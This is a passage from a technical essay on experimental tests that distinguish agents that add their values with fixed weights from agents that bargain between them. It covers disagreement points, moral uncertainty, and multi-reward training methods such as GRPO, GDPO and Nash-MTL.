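A commenter replied that this overlooks what linear utility implies. If Alice values cake linearly, she will give up a certain amount of cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. An agent that gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply can offer both of them such a deal, as the agent with uncertain prices did. If their utilities have diminishing returns, a weighted sum splits the cake anyway. Ngo accepted these points but said the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly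 less than ideal.

Both sides seem right about different questions. The commenter describes what two parties should agree to if they can foresee everything and keep their promises. Ngo is concerned with parties who can't, and a network trained piece by piece may be more like them. But his claim that weighted averages can't include fairness holds only if the agent has no values besides the original two. Training could also produce a third value, a dislike of unequal outcomes, with utility −|u_1 − u_2|. An equally weighted sum of all three gives 0, 0 and 8 on the compromise menu, so the agent picks (4, 4). On the lotteries, the same sum gives 2 for P, Q and N and 10 for M, the same ranking as the ex post product. A preference for M over N could therefore come from a weighted sum that includes a value the experimenter has overlooked.

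### Interpreting a preference for the coin

A preference for N is harder to reproduce with a weighted sum, provided the experimenter can rule out noise. The best design offers N against P+ in some trials and against Q+ in others. A weighted-sum agent with fixed weights that add up to 1 prefers N to P+ only if the first value's weight is below 0.44, and N to Q+ only if it is above 0.56, so it can't prefer N in both pairs. If its weights vary at random between trials, it will sometimes choose N in each pair, but the rates at which it chooses N in the two pairs can't add up to more than 100%.

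Sampling noise doesn't raise that limit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a language model's token probabilities as the choices of an agent with random utility, whose score for each option determines how often it picks that option. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, and at high temperatures, its answers approach an even split. For an adder with equal weights that sum to 1, P+ and Q+ each score half a unit more than N, so it picks N less than half the time in both pairs. Raising the temperature brings those rates closer to 50% but never above it. Neither kind of noise can explain an agent that picks N 80% of the time in both pairs.

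Temperature can make a bargainer hard to detect, though. If P+ and Q+ are both on the menu, an ex ante Nash bargainer does best by randomising between them itself, which gives each value 5.5 on average and a product of 30.25. Its choices then look like those of an indifferent adder, and setting the temperature to zero would remove its deliberate randomising along with the noise. N therefore has to be an explicit option, with the experimenter flipping the coin. An agent that remembers earlier rounds could also alternate between the two options instead of using the coin.

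The agent may also like the coin for its own sake. *Rational Bargaining* lists three reasons to favour a coin flip that have nothing to do with how an arbitrator weighs people's interests. People may care about the procedure, and feel better about losing a public flip than about being passed over. The coin may also break a tie, or prevent a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. The bonuses deal with ties. To check for the other reasons, the experimenter can offer a coin flip between two differently worded options that are both worth (9, 1), with a sure (9.5, 1.5) as the alternative. This flip doesn't improve the second value, so an agent that still chooses it is not bargaining. The experimenter should also swap the options' labels and positions, since *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* counts a choice as a stable preference only if it doesn't depend on the label.

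A preference for N that persists under these controls rules out every fixed weighted sum of the measured utilities, but not an adder that renormalises for each menu by dividing each gain by the largest available for that utility. When the choice is between N and P+, the largest gains are 9.5 and 5. N's shares of them add up to 1.53 and P+'s to 1.30, so this adder picks N. It also prefers N to Q+. A menu with all three options distinguishes it from a Nash bargainer that can't randomise. Both largest gains are then 9.5, and N's shares add up to 1.05, against 1.16 for each of the others, so the adder no longer picks N, but the Nash bargainer still does.

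Even then, the result doesn't single out the Nash solution, because the ex ante max-min and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also prefer N. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) reports that its utilitarian model, in which people's utilities are random, also favours the coin in Diamond's example.

A condition from Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, which Mongin and Pivato describe, can narrow the list. If an agent is indifferent between two options, it should also be indifferent between a 75:25 gamble on them and a 25:75 gamble. The equal-weighted Nash product meets this condition. The product is 8 for both (8, 1) and (2, 4), and about 11.4 for both gambles. The max-min solution fails the condition. It ranks (8, 1) and (1, 4) equally, but the smaller expected utility is 1.75 in one gamble and 2.75 in the other. Epstein and Segal used the condition to derive a family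 of quadratic rules that includes the equal-weighted Nash product, so an agent that passes this test may still be following a different rule.

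## Changing what happens if the values cannot agree

The most direct test for bargaining is to change the disagreement point, the outcome if the values cannot agree, while keeping the options the same. This can change which option a bargaining solution selects, but it doesn't change a fixed weighted sum's choice unless the disagreement outcome itself has the highest total.

If the fallback on the first menu improves from (0, 0) to (3, 0), the Nash products become 4 × 3.5 = 14 for X, 2.5 × 5.5 = 13.75 for Y and 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 for Z. The Nash solution therefore moves from Y to X. Failing to agree is now less bad for the first value, so the bargain gives it more. The equal-weighted sums are still 10.5, 11 and 10.5, and the fallback's sum is only 3, so an adder stays with Y.

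The Nash solution switches when the first value's fallback passes 2.875. If the agent weights its values equally and can't randomise, other rules switch at different points:

| Rule | First value's fallback at the switch from Y to X |
|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | No switch |
| Sum of shares of best gain over the fallback | 1.75 |
| Max-min | 2 |
| Nash solution | 2.875 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 3.5 |

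A move to X therefore rules out the fixed sum but not the normalised one. Raising the first value's fallback in small steps can tell the rules apart if the weights are known, because the switching point depends on them. A Nash bargainer with a bargaining weight of 0.6 on the first value switches at about 1.2, and one with a weight of 0.4 switches at about 4.0. To check for unequal weights, the experimenter can also raise the second value's fallback and note when the agent moves from Y to Z. If the weights are equal, the two switching points are the same.

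A better fallback can also be a cue, like the doughnut in the earlier example. Suppose a dispatcher sends a fast van whenever a delivery robot fails to choose a route. As a control, the experimenter can show the robot the van but assign it to another robot. If the first robot still changes its route, it is not responding to its own fallback.

### Moving the fallback towards the choice

The Nash solution also predicts that the agent should keep choosing the same outcome if the fallback moves in a straight line towards it. For example, the point (2, 2) is on the line from (0, 0) to Y. With the fallback there, the products are 7.5 for X, 12.25 for Y and 7.5 for Z, so the Nash solution is still Y.

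In *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, Peters and van Damme (1991) used this property as the main axiom in a new derivation of the Nash solution. The derivation doesn't use option-set independence. Its main axioms concern changes in the disagreement point while the feasible set stays fixed. Daley and Sadowski's condition about a random draw between the old disagreement point and the agreed outcome expresses the same idea.

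The property holds on any menu, including one with only three options. Write each option's gains as multiples a and b of the chosen option's gains. The chosen option has the largest product, so ab is at most 1. When the fallback moves a fraction t of the way towards the choice, the multiples become a − t and b − t, and the chosen option's become 1 − t. For any option still above the fallback,

√((a − t)(b − t)) + t ≤ √(ab) ≤ 1,

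so its product can't exceed (1 − t)², which is the chosen option's product.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail this test. In the division of 10 units in which the second value can get at most 5, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (6.67, 3.33) when the fallback is (0, 0). Moving the fallback halfway to that solution, to (3.33, 1.67), reduces the best attainable gains from 10 and 5 to 5 and 3.33, and the solution shifts to (6.33, 3.67). The Nash solution starts at (5, 5) and stays there when the fallback moves halfway to it, to (2.5, 2.5).

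A fixed sum also passes this test, as does the equal-gain solution. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, found a second condition that excludes both. The agreement must give each value at least the average of what it would get if each value in turn had all the bargaining power. For example, if the agent has a budget of 12, and the first value costs 1 per unit and the second costs 3, the two extremes are (12, 0) and (0, 4), which average (6, 2). The Nash solution is also (6, 2). The equal-gain solution is (3, 3), which gives the first value too little, and an equal-weighted sum gives (12, 0), which leaves the second value with nothing.

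De Clippel proved that only the Nash solution always satisfies both conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent can randomise and that no value can be at its maximum while another could still increase. With more than two values, the frontier must also be smooth.

### What "no deal" means inside one agent

When two people bargain, they can usually say what will happen if they fail to agree. It is much less clear what failing to agree would mean for two values in one network. The fullest discussion of this problem is in the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which asks what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is right.

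Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories a person finds credible as the parties to a negotiation. Each theory has a cardinal utility function and a bargaining weight equal to the person's credence in it. The person chooses the option with the largest Nash product, in which each theory's weight is its exponent. Splitting one theory into two identical copies doesn't change the choice, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

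Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the bargaining is a metaphor and that there may be no fact about what would happen without agreement. They leave this outcome, the disagreement point, open and look for one that gives sensible advice. Their suggestions include doing nothing, the lowest utility each theory could get, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. For a trained agent, the disagreement point could also be the status quo, meaning whatever happens if the agent carries on as before. This can differ from doing nothing, since a delivery robot that stops in the street blocks the pavement, while one that carries on follows its old route.

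With equal bargaining weights, these candidates can lead to four different choices from the menu of X, Y, Z and V = (14, 0). The utilities for inaction and the status quo are illustrative.

| Fallback | Utilities | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | (0, 0) | Y |
| Status quo | (0, 3) | Z |
| Each value's worst case | (3.5, 0) | X |
| Random choice of which value rules | (8.75, 3.5) | A coin flip between V and Z |

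In the last row, V is the best option by the first value and Z is the best by the second. No single option is at least as good as the coin flip by both values, so the agent flips the coin.

Changing the outcome of inaction will therefore not affect the choices of a Nash bargainer whose fallback is the worst case or the random choice, so that agent will look like an adder. To move those fallbacks, the experimenter has to change the menu, which brings back the difficulties of the option-set tests. Chiappori and colleagues' proof is also a reason to decide before seeing the results which fallback to test.

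Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do find a reason to prefer one version of the worst case. In their example, a grant-maker is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do. The grant-maker has three proposals, each with its value under the all-species theory listed first: cash transfers (10, 10), vegan leaflets (20, 0) and disease eradication (15, 9). Someone then proposes injecting rats with random chemicals, which is worth (−50, 0). This is no better than any other proposal under either theory, so it shouldn't affect the decision.

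With equal credences, however, adding the rat proposal changes which option wins. Before it is added, the worst case is (10, 0), and disease eradication wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, while the other two options have a product of 0. Afterwards, the worst case is (−50, 0), and cash transfers beat disease eradication by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the worst case only over options that are not dominated, which leaves it at (10, 0).

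The fallback can even let a theory with very little credence decide the outcome. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in a theory that gives option A a utility of 1 and option B a utility of 0, and 1% in a theory that reverses these numbers. If failing to agree gives the first theory −100 and the second 0, the Nash solution is B, because the first theory has so much to lose that its bargaining position is very weak. A credence-weighted sum would choose A, scoring it 0.99 against 0.01 for B. An experimenter could test for this by making the fallback terrible for an agent's dominant value and checking whether a minor value starts to determine its choices.

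### One decision or all of them

A bargain can cover a single decision or many. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory, which cares mostly about the donation, and common-sense morality, which cares mostly about not killing. In each cell, the utilitarian score comes first:

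| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, with the worst undominated case as the fallback, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. Each theory gets its way on the choice it cares about more. If she bargains over each choice separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin flip each time, because each choice has only two options and the theories disagree about which is better. Together, the two coin flips give each theory 0 on average, compared with 9 from the joint bargain.

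An agent that adds up its values with equal weights makes the same choices whether decisions arrive together or apart. An experimenter can test this by presenting the same pair of decisions both ways. If the agent compromises when they arrive together but randomises when they arrive apart, that is evidence against fixed weights. If it compromises both times, it may be adding its values, or it may have included both decisions in one bargain.

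The fallback test could also miss an agent that bargains over many decisions together. Suppose the agent faces the first menu 100 times and bargains once over its total utilities. If the fallback rises from (0, 0) to (3, 0) on only one menu, choosing Y every time gives total gains of 547 and 550. Switching once to X changes the gains to 548.5 and 548, which lowers their product from 300,850 to 300,578, so the agent keeps choosing Y. If the fallback is (3, 0) on all 100 menus, the agent does best by choosing X 54 times and Y 46 times. The experimenter should therefore tell the agent which fallback will apply, keep that fallback the same throughout a session, and compare sessions with different fallbacks.

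Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes how bargains could link decisions made at different times. For example, one moral theory strongly opposes eating meat, while another permits it but favours more charity work. Under a bargain, the person eats no meat at dinner and, in exchange, does more charity work later. An experimenter who sees only the dinner would find that the stakes mattered, as they do in a weighted sum.

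### The normalised sum again

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared their model with a normalised weighted sum, which equalises the range or variance of the theories' scores before weighting them by credence. They found that neither needs an independent way to compare theories' units, and that both respond to how much is at stake by each theory's own standards. Both can also ignore dominated options, if the fallback or the normalisation uses only the undominated ones.

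In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the normalised sum to be better than the Nash solution, partly because Jenny's choices under the Nash solution depend on how she groups her decisions. Also, with linear utilities, the Nash solution treats dividing a charity budget between two causes as no better than flipping a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget. They doubted that people who want to divide the money would be equally happy with the coin. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

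The grouping objection also applies to a sum that is range-normalised separately for each decision. When Jenny's choices are separate, each theory gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the options tie. When the choices are combined, the option of letting the two die and reducing extinction risk wins clearly. A normalised sum avoids this problem only if its scales stay fixed across decisions, and then it behaves like an ordinary weighted sum.

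*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025, in the philosophy journal *Ergo*) defends bargaining with a different fallback. Each moral theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. If the theories can't agree, the person spends each share as its theory recommends. This fallback has a clearer meaning than most, at least when the agent is dividing money or time.

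In one of their cases, Jane is equally torn between a theory that wants more people to be born and one that wants fewer. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the theories' utilities are

u_1 = 10f − 10c + 3m and u_2 = −10f + 10c + 3m.

Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. The effects cancel out, so the outcome is worth 0 under both theories. The Nash solution gives all the money to malaria nets, which is worth 3 under each theory.

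Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents, so credence affects the result only through the fallback. If Jane's credences were 60% and 40%, the fallback would be (2, −2), and the Nash solution would put 12% of the money into fertility and 88% into nets. A sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would still give everything to nets. Changing who controls which resources, without changing how the money can be used, could therefore reveal a bargain.

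For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery over which theory to follow as the fallback. In their example, a person can save 10 giraffes, worth (10, 10) under the two theories, save 20 canaries, worth (20, 5), or take a compromise worth (16, 8). A fair lottery between the two theories' favourites is worth (15, 7.5), and only the compromise improves on that under both theories. An equal-weighted sum favours the canaries over the compromise, by 25 to 24. But if each theory's gains are first divided by its best gain, the sum favours the compromise, by 1.6 to 1.5, so this case doesn't distinguish bargaining from a normalised sum.

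On how to group decisions, Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a bargain should cover whatever plans the person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can decide on both of her choices at once, but nobody can settle a lifetime's choices in advance. That seems a reasonable answer for a person seeking advice, but with a trained agent, the experimenter still has to find out how far ahead the agent can commit itself.

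### Adders that care about losses

An adder can respond to the fallback if it uses the fallback as a reference point. Suppose the agent measures each value's gain or loss relative to the fallback, doubles any loss and adds the two numbers. When the fallback is (7, 0), Y is 1.5 below it for the first value, which counts as −3, and 5.5 above it for the second, for a total of 2.5. X totals 3.5 and Z totals 0, so the agent switches from Y to X, as a bargainer might.

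At (3, 0), no option involves a loss. The totals are 7.5 for X, 8 for Y and 7.5 for Z, so this adder stays with Y while the Nash bargainer moves to X. The loss-averse adder switches only when the first value's fallback passes 6, and an adder that refuses any option below the fallback switches once that fallback passes 5.5. The experimenter should therefore keep the fallback below every option. On this menu, that leaves a narrow range, from 2.875 to 3.5, in which the Nash bargainer switches and these two adders don't.

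This precaution doesn't exclude an adder whose values have diminishing returns to gains over the fallback. If each value contributes the logarithm of its gain, the sum makes the same choices among sure options as the Nash product. Gambles that affect only one value can distinguish this adder from a Nash bargainer with a linear utility function. For example, the test could hold the second value's gain fixed and give the first value's payoff an even chance of being 4 or 9. With a fallback of 0, the logarithmic adder is indifferent between this gamble and a sure 6. With a fallback of 3, the possible gains are 1 and 6, and the equivalent sure payoff drops to about 5.45. The Nash bargainer is indifferent at 6.5 with either fallback, because the fallback doesn't change how it ranks gambles for a single value.

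### How strongly people respond

Human bargainers respond to the fallback less than the theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people divide a sum of money with changing opponents. Each round had unequal, randomly drawn disagreement payoffs, which both players knew. The players responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in their own disagreement payoff and in their opponent's. This happened both in free negotiation and in a game where each player demanded an amount. It persisted in later rounds and when the stakes changed moderately.

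In the 10-unit division, the Nash solution moves from (5, 5) to (7, 3) when the first value's fallback rises from 0 to 4. A bargainer that responded half as much would move to (6, 4). On the first menu, the same bargainer would treat a fallback of (3, 0) like one of (1.5, 0) and stay with Y, so it would look exactly like an adder. A larger fallback wouldn't fix this, because even the limit of 3.5 would count as only 1.75, and a switch needs 2.875.

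Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard expected-utility models can't explain the weak response, even with risk aversion, but that a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs can. In Navarro and Veszteg's more extreme "deal-me-out" pattern, the fallback has no effect until it exceeds an equal share. A learned agent with an additional value that favours equal outcomes might respond weakly for a similar reason.

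A finely divisible resource is therefore a better test than a menu of three options, because it can reveal a partial response. The experimenter should remove any division that leaves a value at or below its highest fallback in the experiment, and offer the same remaining divisions throughout. If the agent's choice still moves steadily towards whichever value's fallback has improved, a fixed weighted sum can't explain it, even if the movement is only half what the Nash solution predicts.

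## Running the tests on trained policies

Unlike an economist who studies people, an experimenter who trains a policy can choose its reward. When a policy has several goals, experimenters usually add up their rewards with fixed weights, so a weighted sum is the natural first guess about what the policy has learned. Whether that guess is right depends on what a reward can express and how training uses it.

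### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied which goals can be expressed by a single Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent has rewards R_1, ..., R_k, and J_i is a policy's expected discounted total of R_i. A multi-objective goal is any rule that ranks all policies by these totals, for example by the smallest of them. A single reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order.

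Their theorem is that if any Markov reward does this, then so does one of the form

R = w_1·R_1 + ... + w_k·R_k

with fixed weights. A corollary rules out every goal that maximises a non-linear function of the totals, unless that function is a weighted sum in disguise, such as the cube of one. The Nash product (J_1 − d_1)·(J_2 − d_2) is non-linear, so no Markov reward ranks policies by it, apart from degenerate cases such as two rewards that always rise and fall together. Skalse and Abate show that max-min goals also fail, again with a few exceptions, and so do lexicographic goals, in which the second reward only breaks ties in the first.

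As they point out, this is Harsanyi's theorem carried over to reinforcement learning. The agent's possible histories replace outcomes, and the separate rewards replace the members of society. The new version needed its own proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and compared all gambles over them, but an environment can have infinitely many histories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles.

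A training algorithm that maximises a summed reward therefore scores policies exactly as an adder would. But the theorem is about rankings of policies, and an experimenter usually has only one policy. Skalse and Abate also show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. So a Nash bargainer's behaviour in one environment can also be optimal under a summed reward with the weights 1/(J_i − d_i) from the first section, and an experimenter can tell the two rules apart only by changing the environment.

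The theorem also assumes a fixed set of states. Skalse and Abate give the example of a max-min agent that can choose between one unit of the first reward and one unit of the second. Its best choice depends on how much of each it already has, which an ordinary state may not record. Malerba and Mannion (2021), in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, deal with this by showing the agent its running totals and rewarding it at each step for the change in their utility. The same method would work for a product: if the totals rise from (2, 3) to (3, 3), the product rises from 6 to 9, so the reward is 3. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final product. An agent that can see its totals could therefore learn an ex post product from a single reward, so training with a single reward doesn't prove that an agent adds its values.

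### What training leaves open

Even a plain summed reward determines the agent's behaviour only in situations that come up in training. Suppose every training menu resembles X, Y and Z. An equal-weighted adder, a Nash bargainer and a Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainer all pick Y, so the reward doesn't favour any of the three rules. Their choices differ only on a menu like P, Q and R. Similarly, the maze policy's two goals favoured the same actions during training. Which rule the network learns may therefore depend on which is easiest to represent, and could differ between training runs.

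A trained policy may not reflect the weights in its reward even in familiar situations. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either of two training algorithms. It rose clearly only when the weight on length fell to 0.25. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned brevity first, whatever its weight, because brevity is much easier to learn than correctness.

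They got a steadier response by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct. Both rewards are either 0 or 1, so the new length reward is the product of the original two. Two policies with the same accuracy and the same share of short answers can therefore receive different rewards, depending on how often their short answers are correct. The ex post product behaved the same way in the coin-flip tests, where it ranked M above N. An experimenter should therefore read the reward code before assuming that a policy was trained on an additive reward.

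### Agents with known rules

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) chose rules for combining two moral theories and trained agents to follow them. Their results are useful for calibrating the tests because they show what the tests would find when the rule is already known.

The agents live in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley moves one square per step towards X people. The agent can step onto a switch, which diverts the trolley to a side track, and in one version it can also push a large man into the trolley's path. Utilitarianism counts everyone who comes to harm, while deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. These are the scores:

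| Task | Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley into 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Divert the trolley into 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley into 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

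The agent also receives its credence in each theory as an input. Ecoffet and Lehman could therefore test one trained agent at 300 credences and 300 values of X from 1 to 10.

Their first rule is called Nash voting. A separate network represents each theory and starts every episode with a budget of votes. At each step, the networks vote for or against each action, drawing on their budgets to do so. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Reinforcement learning trains each network to do as well as possible by its own theory's standards.

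Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The voters compete for control of the agent. This is not the Nash bargaining solution, since the procedure neither maximises a product of gains nor refers to a disagreement point. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that the outcome can be worse for both theories than another available one.

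In the classic task, the theory with the higher credence determined the action whatever the value of X, because each network spent its whole budget on its preferred action. A Nash bargainer would also ignore X, but if its fallback is each theory's worst outcome and its bargaining weights are the credences, it would divert the trolley with a probability equal to its credence in utilitarianism.

Nash voting did respond to the stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems and the vote budget had to cover both. If X was low in the first problem, it was worth saving votes for the second, where X might be higher. The result of a stakes test can therefore depend on whether the agent expects more decisions.

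In the double task, the agent can compromise by diverting the trolley into two people. Under Nash voting, it almost never did. It took the option favoured by whichever theory had more credence, either pushing the man or doing nothing. It sometimes compromised when the networks had trained against opponents with varying goals, which made the other side's votes harder to predict.

A Nash bargainer would choose the compromise, diverting the trolley. With X = 10 and a fallback of (−10, −4), the gains are (9, 0) for pushing, (8, 3) for diverting and (0, 4) for doing nothing, so only diverting has a product above zero. An equal-weighted sum would also divert, so this task distinguishes Nash voting from the Nash solution, but not the Nash solution from adding. Putting eight people on the side track would distinguish the Nash solution from adding. If deontology still scores diverting at −1, the gains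 become (9, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 4), and no weighted sum would choose to divert, but a Nash bargainer that can't randomise still would.

### Variance voting and the doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman's second rule, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by making each theory's votes reflect its actual preferences. The agent takes the action with the largest

C_1·(Q_1 − μ_1)/σ_1 + C_2·(Q_2 − μ_2)/σ_2.

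Here C_i is the credence in theory i, Q_i is the total score the theory expects after the action, and μ_i is the average of Q_i over the available actions. σ_i measures how much Q_i varies between actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. This is a normalised weighted sum with weights C_i/σ_i.

Policies trained with variance voting took the stakes into account in the classic task and chose the compromise in the double task when the credences were similar. To test rescaling, Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied deontology's scores by 10 and retrained the policies. Variance voting produced the same choices as before, but a credence-weighted sum of the raw scores did not.

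A rule can respond to stakes yet ignore scale, as in a simplified version of the classic task with one choice and X spread evenly between 1 and 10. Utilitarianism's σ is about 2.6 and deontology's is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when (X − 1)/2.6 is greater than 1/0.5, or when X is above 6.2. Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 also multiplies its σ by 10, so the threshold doesn't change. The agent still responds to a larger X in a single episode, because σ is averaged over many episodes and barely changes. Under the raw sum, the same multiplication moves the threshold from 2 to 11, so the agent never diverts the trolley.

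Adding the doomsday action reversed many of variance voting's choices, although the agent never triggered doomsday. In the simplified task, doomsday raises utilitarianism's σ from 2.6 to about 140 and deontology's from 0.5 to about 4.5. At X = 10 without doomsday, utilitarianism's preference for diverting, divided by its σ, is 9/2.6 ≈ 3.5, while deontology's preference for doing nothing, divided by its σ, is 2. With doomsday available, utilitarianism's figure falls to 0.06 and deontology's to 0.22, so the agent does nothing. Nash voting made the same choices with or without doomsday.

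This reversal is not a sure sign of adding, because a Nash bargainer can also end up doing nothing. With equal credences and each theory's worst outcome as its fallback, a Nash bargainer at X = 10 would flip a fair coin in the classic task. Doomsday moves the fallback to (−300, −10). The Nash products are then 299 × 9 = 2,691 for diverting and 290 × 10 = 2,900 for doing nothing, so the bargainer does nothing.

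The doomsday comparison also involves two separately trained agents. In Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, the network that estimates σ receives only the credences as input. If an agent trained without doomsday then encountered it, its weights and its choice should stay the same. The reversal happens because retraining produces new estimates of σ, so a test on a frozen policy could miss it.

The evidence is qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, and Nash voting was often unstable. In unstable cases, they showed the results they judged best represented the equilibrium. The calibration is still informative, because an experimenter who tried only the classic and doomsday tasks would have seen that neither the stakes nor the extra option affected Nash voting. They could easily have mistaken it for a Nash bargainer, an error the double task would have corrected.

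*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning method in which the people responsible for a system rank several moral theories in lexicographic order, with ties allowed. This rule is neither a weighted sum nor a form of bargaining, so an experimenter should include it among the possibilities.

### Changing a reward's scale and retraining

Running the rescaling test on a trained policy by multiplying one reward by a constant and training again does not reliably show whether the policy adds or bargains, because a policy that bargains could still behave differently after retraining and one that adds could behave the same.

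Retraining with a rescaled reward can change a bargainer's choice because the reward's scale may turn into a bargaining weight. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses such weights to control the trade-off between training tasks. With a larger reward for the second value, training more strongly favours behaviour that serves it, which could increase its bargaining weight. If doubling the reward also doubled that weight relative to the first value's, the retrained bargainer would switch from Y to Z on the first menu, as an equal-weighted adder would.

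An adder, however, can stay the same because the training algorithm removes the scale. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, the model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's total reward with the group's average. It divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the "advantage", which determines how strongly training reinforces the response. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up first.

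Liu and colleagues' GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) changes the order. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, then adds the results. Suppose a group of three responses earns the rewards of X, Y and Z. Y gets an advantage of 0.19, and X and Z each get −0.09. If the second reward doubles, its average and standard deviation double as well, so the advantages stay the same. Under GRPO, the advantages would then be 0.83 for Z and 0.28 for Y, so training would favour Z. (GDPO also normalises across the whole batch afterwards, but this doesn't change the order.)

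Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the same separate normalisation in *MO-GRPO*. They proved that, with this method, multiplying any reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the order of the advantages unchanged, and that GRPO lacks this property. In GRPO, the reward that varies most has the most influence on the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage in large groups are about 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO, but about 0.71 each after separate normalisation.

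Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a choice between 50 options with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and roughly 0.1. Over five training runs, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while their method learned all three. In another experiment, they used GRPO to train a model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and wrote simple English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability.

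Separate normalisation is now in practical use. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent with GDPO, and *Decomposer* (2026), which turns sheet music into programs, describes the method. *Decomposer*'s formula adds a small constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance is only approximate and breaks down when a reward is very small. *Plan-R1* (2025) points out that even plain GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation, gives more influence to situations where rewards vary little within the group. This can distort training when the scales of the rewards are meant to express priorities.

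GDPO applies the weights after normalisation, so multiplying a reward by 2 has no effect, but doubling its weight does. In GRPO the two changes are equivalent. Experimenters therefore need to report whether they changed the reward's scale or its weight. Even changing the weight may have little effect if one goal is much easier to learn, as the experiment with the length reward showed.

Tests on the frozen policies can resolve the ambiguity, because the two rules respond differently to prices even after retraining changes the weights. If the earlier budget of 12 units is 12 steps, and red items cost one step and green items two, a linear adder buys only red and a Nash bargainer splits its steps evenly. Suppose the reward for green is then doubled and both agents are retrained. If the adder's weight on green doubles, it still spends all its steps on one colour at almost any price, but it will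 accept green items that cost up to twice as much as red ones. If the bargainer's weight on green doubles relative to red, it spends four steps on red and eight on green whatever the prices.

### Bargaining during training

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) builds the Nash solution into training. When one network learns several tasks, each task has its own gradient, which shows how to adjust the network's parameters to improve on that task. The paper's method, Nash-MTL, treats each adjustment as a bargain between the tasks. A task's utility is its expected improvement from the adjustment, and the disagreement point is to leave the parameters as they are.

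The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients in which each task's weight is 1 divided by its gain, the same formula that reproduced Nash's barter. With two tasks, this means scaling the gradients to equal length and adding them. A task can't dominate just because its loss is on a larger scale.

Navon and colleagues tried Nash-MTL on ten tasks for a simulated robot, such as pressing a button or opening a window. Over ten training runs, one policy trained with this method had an average success rate of 91%, compared with 49% for a standard shared policy and 90% for ten separate policies.

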